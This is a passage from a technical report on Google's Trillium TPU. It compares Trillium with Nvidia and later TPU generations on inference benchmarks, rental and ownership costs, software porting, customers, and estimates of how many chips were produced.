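The size of the advantage is much less certain. It shrinks to 7% at 8,192 tokens, where it should have grown, and then returns to 45%. Each run had only 30 prompts, so the one with 1,024-token inputs lasted about eleven seconds at peak speed. The two systems used different versions of vLLM. The paper also says that both systems stored the key-value cache in bf16, but elsewhere it lists an 8-bit format for Trillium and attributes part of the gain to that format.

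The delays in the last row can't be right as described. Processing the exact input length of 15,360 tokens with 31 billion parameters takes about 950 trillion operations. At their theoretical peaks, the Trillium chips would need 130 milliseconds and the H100s about 480, far longer than the reported 62 and 99. vLLM may have processed the same prompts in an earlier run and reused its stored results. This might also explain the 61-millisecond delay at 4,096 tokens, which is the basis for the paper's claim of a 23.6-fold faster response. That delay is physically possible, but Ronan measured 0.76 seconds for a single 5,000-token request to a slightly smaller model on the same number of chips.

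### Why the tests disagree

The results differ mostly because they are based on different prices for an H100. Kishnani and colleagues paid Google $22.12 an hour for two, or $11.06 each, while Ronan used $2.99. Applying each price to both sets of measurements brings the results much closer together. The table shows the cost of a token on Trillium divided by its cost on an H100.

| Test | H100 at $2.99 an hour | H100 at $11.06 an hour |
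|---|---|---|
| Ronan, 5,000 input tokens | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| Kishnani and colleagues, short inputs | 3.8 | 1.0 |
| Kishnani and colleagues, 4,096 input tokens | 2.2 | 0.6 |

Both tests found that two H100s roughly match eight Trillium chips, except on the longer inputs in the newer test. Artificial Analysis's ratio of 4.8 would also fit these results fairly well if it used an H100 price near Ronan's. A customer who must stay on Google Cloud can therefore reasonably choose Trillium, but one who can rent H100s elsewhere would usually pay less for them. Even at the three-year price of $1.22, Trillium would cost 1.7 times as much per token as the H100s in Ronan's test.

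The ranking of GPUs also depends on the type of price used. In the figures Diakov reported, the MI300X costs twice as much per token as the H100. SemiAnalysis' *Llama 3.3 70B — H100 vs MI300X Performance per Dollar* puts both at $0.22 per million tokens, at 53 tokens per second per user, because it uses the cost of owning the chips in large volumes. This report has no figure for Trillium based on ownership cost, and Google's cost of running it may be far below what it charges customers.

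Performance also depends on the model. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* explains that Trillium works best with matrix dimensions in multiples of 256. It lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B as a bad match because the model's attention layers work in blocks of 64. Llama 3.3 70B uses blocks of 128, which is also too narrow. Google's own Gemma 4 31B uses 256 and 512, so it suits Trillium better than the model Artificial Analysis tested.

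The tests also load the machines differently. Artificial Analysis keeps adding users as long as each still gets 30 tokens per second. Kishnani and colleagues never had more than 30 requests in progress, so their test can't show how either system performs with the hundreds of simultaneous users that Trillium needs to keep its multipliers busy.

On short inputs, two H100s slightly outperform eight Trillium chips, even though the Trillium chips have twice the total memory bandwidth. Kishnani and colleagues attribute the H100's lead to its higher bandwidth per chip. But each system divides the model among all its chips, so total bandwidth is what matters, and something else must offset Trillium's advantage.

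The links between chips may be one limit on Trillium's performance. In *CCL-Bench 1.0*, Ding, Oh and colleagues (2026) recorded detailed timelines of AI programs running on Trillium and on Nvidia's older A100. They then replayed the timelines in a simulator, keeping the measured computing times but doubling the speed of the links. The improvement was up to 103 times as large on Trillium as on the A100 for inference, and up to 23 times as large for training.

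Those ratios exaggerate the difference, because the A100 gains almost nothing and any gain on Trillium looks huge by comparison. Ding and colleagues also couldn't run their two largest training jobs on TPUs. A larger gain on Trillium is still plausible, because a single ICI link on Trillium is a third as fast as the A100's connection within a server, and splitting a model among eight chips requires more exchanges than splitting it between two.

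The other possible explanation is software, which is still changing. In 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis described improvements to the code that runs open models on TPUs and expected the software for outside customers to mature rapidly. Trillium may therefore perform better today than it did in the older tests.

### Moving software from GPUs

A customer who switches to Trillium may have to rewrite software. Most AI developers write for GPUs in PyTorch, which normally runs each operation as the program reaches it. JAX, Google's alternative, uses the XLA compiler to translate the whole calculation into a fixed program before running it. That program only works for data of one shape, so a batch with a different length requires a new compilation.

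When Kishnani and colleagues trained Gemma 4 31B on v5p chips, the first step took three to eight minutes to compile. Trillium uses the same compiler. To serve the finished model on Trillium, vLLM prepared programs for a set of input lengths from 16 to 2,048 tokens, which took about eight minutes at every fresh start unless the operator saved the results. It then padded each input with dummy tokens to the next prepared length. The researchers say this padding made the delay between tokens slightly longer on Trillium in the slowest 1% of cases, at 22.3 milliseconds compared with 20.5 on the H100s.

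Porting the training code took about a week. The team used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices beside them. The JAX version of Gemma had different layer names and stored two sets of attention weights as one. The team also had to correct how the LoRA software divided the new matrices among chips, because it used settings that fit only the original weights. They rebuilt the data pipeline and wrote their own converter to turn the trained model back into the standard format that other programs read.

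Other obstacles had little to do with JAX. Only one of the system images the team tried on Trillium worked, and only one zone had eight chips available. On Trillium, vLLM ran only from Google's prepared software container and failed to load a model from the local disk. On GPUs, the team just pointed vLLM to the downloaded files.

The work needed to move a program to TPUs depends on the framework it already uses. AlphaFold 3 already used JAX, and Pazienza got it running on TPUs by adding seven lines of code. Google Cloud also supports PyTorch on TPUs, so a team doesn't necessarily have to switch to JAX, but its code must still go through the XLA compiler.

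## Who used Trillium, how many exist, and what replaced it

Few companies have said publicly that they moved their work to Trillium. When the chip became generally available, Lohmeyer named one outside customer, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer of language models. Its chief technology officer, Barak Lenz, said that AI21 had used TPUs since v4 and expected Trillium to speed up the development of its next models. He gave no measurements and didn't say that AI21 had trained any released model on the chip.

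AI21's models may suit Trillium, though. Lenz mentioned two kinds, Mamba and Jamba. Mamba layers condense earlier text into a fixed-size summary instead of keeping a key-value cache. Jamba mixes Mamba layers with ordinary attention layers, so its caches take up less of Trillium's scarce memory.

Kakao, which runs South Korea's KakaoTalk messaging service, adopted TPUs and JAX because its GPU systems were running into limits on power and budget, according to *An efficient path to production AI* (Ryu, Kim and Kilaru, 2025). To check the new software, Kakao trained a 2.1-billion-parameter version of its Kanana model from scratch and got results comparable to those on GPUs. It then used v5e chips to turn that model into a mixture-of-experts model with 13.4 billion parameters.

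Kakao later got early access to Trillium. After changing a few settings, its engineers measured 2.7 times the throughput they had on v5e. That is less than the training speedup of up to 4 times that Google advertised, but enough to cut costs by about 17% at US list prices. Ryu and colleagues don't say which models or how many chips the figure covers. Google Cloud credited Trillium and open models with helping Kakao quickly obtain a model that handles Korean well, Asia Business Daily reported.

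Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* also features the driverless-car company Nuro and the video software company Lightricks, but doesn't name the chip generation they use. It lists the trading firm Citadel Securities as a user of Ironwood. Google, which says it trained Gemini 2.0 on Trillium, is still the chip's most important known user.

### Who makes the chip and what it costs Google

Google designs the overall architecture of its TPUs. Broadcom, a US chip company, handles the physical design, orders the chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and sells them to Google, according to the research group Epoch AI. The Next Platform complained in 2024 that Google had not disclosed the manufacturing process.

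Epoch AI estimates that a Trillium chip costs Broadcom $1,600 to $1,900 to make. The estimate covers the processor, the HBM, TSMC's advanced packaging, and parts such as the circuit board. Broadcom probably keeps about 60% of the selling price as gross profit, so Google pays an estimated $3,400 to $5,000 per chip. The table uses Epoch AI's median prices, which exclude networking.

| Chip | Estimated price to Google | Price per TFLOP/s of bf16 peak | Price per GB/s of HBM bandwidth |
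|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v5e | $2,700 | $13.71 | $3.30 |
| TPU v5p | $6,000 | $13.07 | $2.17 |
| Trillium | $4,100 | $4.47 | $2.50 |
| Ironwood | $12,000 | $5.20 | $1.64 |

Trillium's arithmetic was very cheap for Google. On these estimates, even its successor, Ironwood, costs more per operation, although Ironwood's price is uncertain. One research firm estimated that price at $8,000, which would make Ironwood cheaper than Trillium in both columns. The same firm's estimate for Trillium, $4,000, is close to Epoch AI's.

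At the on-demand rate of $2.70 an hour, renting a Trillium chip for about nine weeks costs as much as the chip's estimated price. Google also pays for servers, networks, buildings and electricity, and it earns nothing from idle chips, so this comparison does not measure its profit.

### How many chips exist

Google doesn't disclose how many TPUs it has, so Epoch AI estimates the number from Broadcom's revenue. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI chips and networking in the 2025 fiscal year. Custom AI chips made up about 65% of that, or $13 billion, and Google probably accounted for $12 billion. Epoch AI then divides Google's spending by the average price of a TPU.

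The average price depends on the mix of TPU generations. Epoch AI assumes that Trillium replaced v5e in late 2024 with little overlap and stayed in production through 2025. Google also bought v5p chips throughout 2025 and Ironwood chips in the second half.

At $4,100 each, the full $12 billion would have bought 2.9 million Trillium chips, so the number for that fiscal year should be well below that. If one third to two thirds of the money went to Trillium, Google bought roughly one to two million. This range only illustrates the method and is not Epoch AI's estimate. It leaves out chips from the first months of production and any that Broadcom delivered later.

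Epoch AI's estimate of the mix is a weak point because it relies heavily on conversations with experts and analysts. Most of the group's 90% confidence intervals for chip sales span a factor of about two. The group also counts chips that Broadcom has made, some of which may not yet be running in a data center.

Epoch AI estimates that Google held more AI computing power at the end of 2025 than Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, mainly because of its TPUs. Trillium's share of Google's total must have fallen since then. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs with the combined computing power of 2 million Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That average of 2.5 H100s per chip suggests that few of the new chips were Trillium, which has slightly less computing power than one H100.

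### What an H100-equivalent leaves out

Researchers often add up different AI chips in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides each chip's peak rate for 8-bit operations by that of an H100. Trillium can do 1,836 trillion such operations per second and the H100 1,979 trillion:

1,836 / 1,979 = 0.93

Nvidia also advertises 3,958 trillion operations per second for the H100, but that rate requires half the values in a matrix to be zeros in a regular pattern, which the chip can skip. Using that figure, a Trillium chip would count as 0.46 of an H100.

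The conversion to H100-equivalents ignores memory. Trillium has 32 GB of memory, compared with 80 GB on the H100, and about half the memory bandwidth. The table shows what 1,000 H100-equivalents of each chip contain.

| Chip | Number of chips | Total HBM | Total HBM bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,000 | 80 TB | 3,350 TB/s |
| TPU v5e | about 5,020 | 80 TB | 4,110 TB/s |
| Trillium | 1,078 | 34 TB | 1,770 TB/s |
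| Ironwood | 429 | 88 TB | 3,130 TB/s |

If Google replaced some v5e chips with Trillium chips worth the same number of H100-equivalents, it would lose 57% of the memory and bandwidth those chips provided. That might matter little for training, where Epoch AI notes that the conversion to H100-equivalents is most accurate because arithmetic is usually the bottleneck. But for a chatbot with few simultaneous users, the Trillium chips could generate text at most about half as fast as the equivalent number of H100s.

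*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* applies the index to chip sales. Capacity for agentic inference, in which a model works through a task in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Capacity per H100-equivalent therefore rose by about 77%.

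A count of H100-equivalents does not reflect that change. It would be the same for a company with Trillium chips and a company with equal computing power in Ironwood chips, although the second would have about 2.6 times the memory. Comparisons between countries have the same problem, since a country with older chips may have a different balance of arithmetic and memory from one that bought recently.

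### Ironwood

Google announced Ironwood on 9 April 2025 and made it generally available that November (Lynskey, *Google TPUs Series*). The Ironwood figures below come from Jouppi and colleagues.

| | Trillium | Ironwood | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| bf16 peak (TFLOP/s) | 918 | 2,307 | 2.5× |
| 8-bit peak (trillion operations/s) | 1,836 (int8) | 4,614 (FP8) | 2.5× |
| HBM capacity | 32 GB | 192 GiB | about 6× |
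| HBM bandwidth (GB/s) | 1,638 | 7,300 | 4.5× |
| ICI bandwidth, one way (GB/s) | 400 | 600 | 1.5× |
| Chips per pod | 256 | 9,216 | 36× |
| Pod bisection bandwidth (TB/s) | 3.2 | 76.8 | 24× |

Ironwood's memory bandwidth grew more than its compute, which lowered the ratio of bf16 compute to bandwidth from 560 FLOPs per byte on Trillium to about 316. Ironwood therefore needs far fewer simultaneous users to keep its multipliers busy.

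The 70-billion-parameter model that needed eight Trillium chips fits on a single Ironwood chip, with about 66 GB left for key-value caches. That chip doesn't have to exchange results with others, and it can read the weights in 19 milliseconds, which limits a single user to 52 tokens per second. Eight Ironwood chips could read the weights in 2.4 milliseconds, compared with 10.7 milliseconds for eight Trillium chips.

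Vahdat and Lohmeyer (2025) claimed in *Announcing Ironwood TPUs General Availability and new Axion VMs* that Ironwood has more than four times Trillium's performance per chip for both training and inference. This is plausible for generating text, since memory bandwidth rose 4.5-fold. It is harder to explain for training, because peak compute rose only 2.5-fold in number formats of the same length. A fourfold gain in training would therefore require much better utilization or a switch to a shorter format. For example, Ironwood's peak in FP8, an 8-bit format, is 5 times Trillium's in the 16-bit format bf16.

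Google mixed number formats when it compared Ironwood with v5p. It calculated the advertised tenfold increase in peak performance by dividing Ironwood's 4,614 teraflops in FP8 by v5p's 459 teraflops in bf16. This is partly justified because v5p does FP8 arithmetic no faster than bf16.

The larger pod also changes how Google assigns chips to jobs. An Ironwood pod consists of 144 blocks of 64 chips. Optical switches, which redirect light with tiny mirrors, connect the blocks, so a job can use blocks from anywhere in the pod. Four jobs of 2,048 chips each leave 16 blocks spare in case hardware fails.

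### Ironwood against Nvidia's chips

Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026), in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*, published SemiAnalysis's first tests of Ironwood in September 2026. They ran the open model Qwen3.5 397B in FP8, with about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, on Ironwood and on Nvidia's B200 and B300. When each user received 100 tokens per second, the costs per million tokens, counting input and output, were:

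| Chip | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|
| Ironwood | $0.181 |
| Nvidia B200 | $0.222 |
| Nvidia B300 | $0.276 |

At 20 tokens per second per user, Ironwood processed about 5% more tokens per second than Nvidia's B200 or B300, and 50% more per dollar than the B200. Ironwood users waited an average of 5.4 seconds for a reply to begin, compared with 3.8 on the B200 and 2.4 on the B300. At a median response time of about 30 seconds, the B200 was cheaper.

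The test conditions favored Ironwood in one important respect, because they excluded FP4, a 4-bit format that Nvidia's newer chips support and Ironwood doesn't. Ibarra and colleagues say that Nvidia keeps the lead when it uses FP4, at some loss of quality. Nvidia's larger GB300 systems were also about 30% better per dollar at medium response times when they ran prompt processing and text generation on separate chips, which the outside software for TPUs couldn't yet do efficiently. Google's engineers had spent hundreds of hours tuning TPUs for this first model, so other models may not run as well at first.

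These costs are for owning the chips, so they aren't comparable with the rental-based results for Trillium. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that an Ironwood chip-hour costs Google $1.03, and their performance figures imply about $1.21 for an outside buyer. Google rents out Trillium for almost the same amount, $1.22 an hour, on a three-year commitment. The rental price has to cover Google's profit, but a company large enough to buy its own TPUs would have little reason to rent Trillium at that rate.

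### The eighth generation

Google introduced two eighth-generation chips in April 2026, TPU 8t for training and TPU 8i for inference. heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* lists their specifications. The last column gives the number of sequences each chip needs to keep its multipliers busy in FP4. In bf16, Trillium needs about 560 and Ironwood 316.

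| Chip | FP4 peak (TFLOP/s) | HBM capacity | HBM bandwidth (GB/s) | Sequences needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU 8t | 12,600 | 216 GB | 6,528 | about 480 |
| TPU 8i | 10,100 | 288 GB | 8,601 | about 290 |

The training chip has a balance closer to Trillium's and less memory bandwidth than Ironwood. The inference chip has more bandwidth and 384 MB of fast on-chip memory, three times as much as the training chip. Google chose this size to fit the key-value caches of reasoning models, according to its *Our eighth generation TPUs*. Trillium had to use one design for both training and inference.

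In November 2026 Google announced two more systems, TPU 8i Max and TPU 8tx. TPU 8i Max puts two chips in one package, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reworks TPU silicon into specialized systems for agents and security*, and doubles both the compute and the memory bandwidth of 8i. TPU 8tx is for confidential inference and small training jobs. In mid-November Google Cloud still listed all four eighth-generation systems as "coming soon", so Ironwood was the newest generally available TPU.

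### TPUs outside Google's cloud

For years, customers could only rent TPUs. Ibarra and colleagues describe Ironwood as the first generation that Google sells outright to compete for other companies' inference work. In *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, Vahdat (2026) confirmed that customers can now install TPUs in their own data centers and said that TPUs have nearly 100 customers.

The largest known TPU commitment is from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, which announced in 2025 that it planned to use up to one million TPUs. SemiAnalysis estimated that Anthropic would buy about 400,000 of them and rent the other 600,000 from Google. Anthropic's statement in the Ironwood announcement was about Ironwood. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) also names Oracle, OpenAI and Meta as TPU customers, without specifying which generation they use. None of these sources links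 the deals to Trillium.

### What Google offers Trillium for now

Google Cloud still rents out Trillium. In mid-November 2026, its product page listed the chip as generally available. Google Cloud's *Train a model using TPU v6e* recommends it for training, fine-tuning and serving transformers (the design behind most language models), image generators and convolutional networks (an older design common in image recognition). Customers can rent a single chip for testing, or an eight-chip machine that Google Cloud has optimized for inference.

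Google Cloud publishes ready-made Trillium setups for training Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and two Mixtral mixture-of-experts models. Its setup for DeepSeek 3, which has 671 billion parameters, uses the older v5p. Memory is a likely reason, since at 12 bytes per parameter, the weights and optimizer data alone would take up 8.1 TB of the 8.2 TB in a full Trillium pod.
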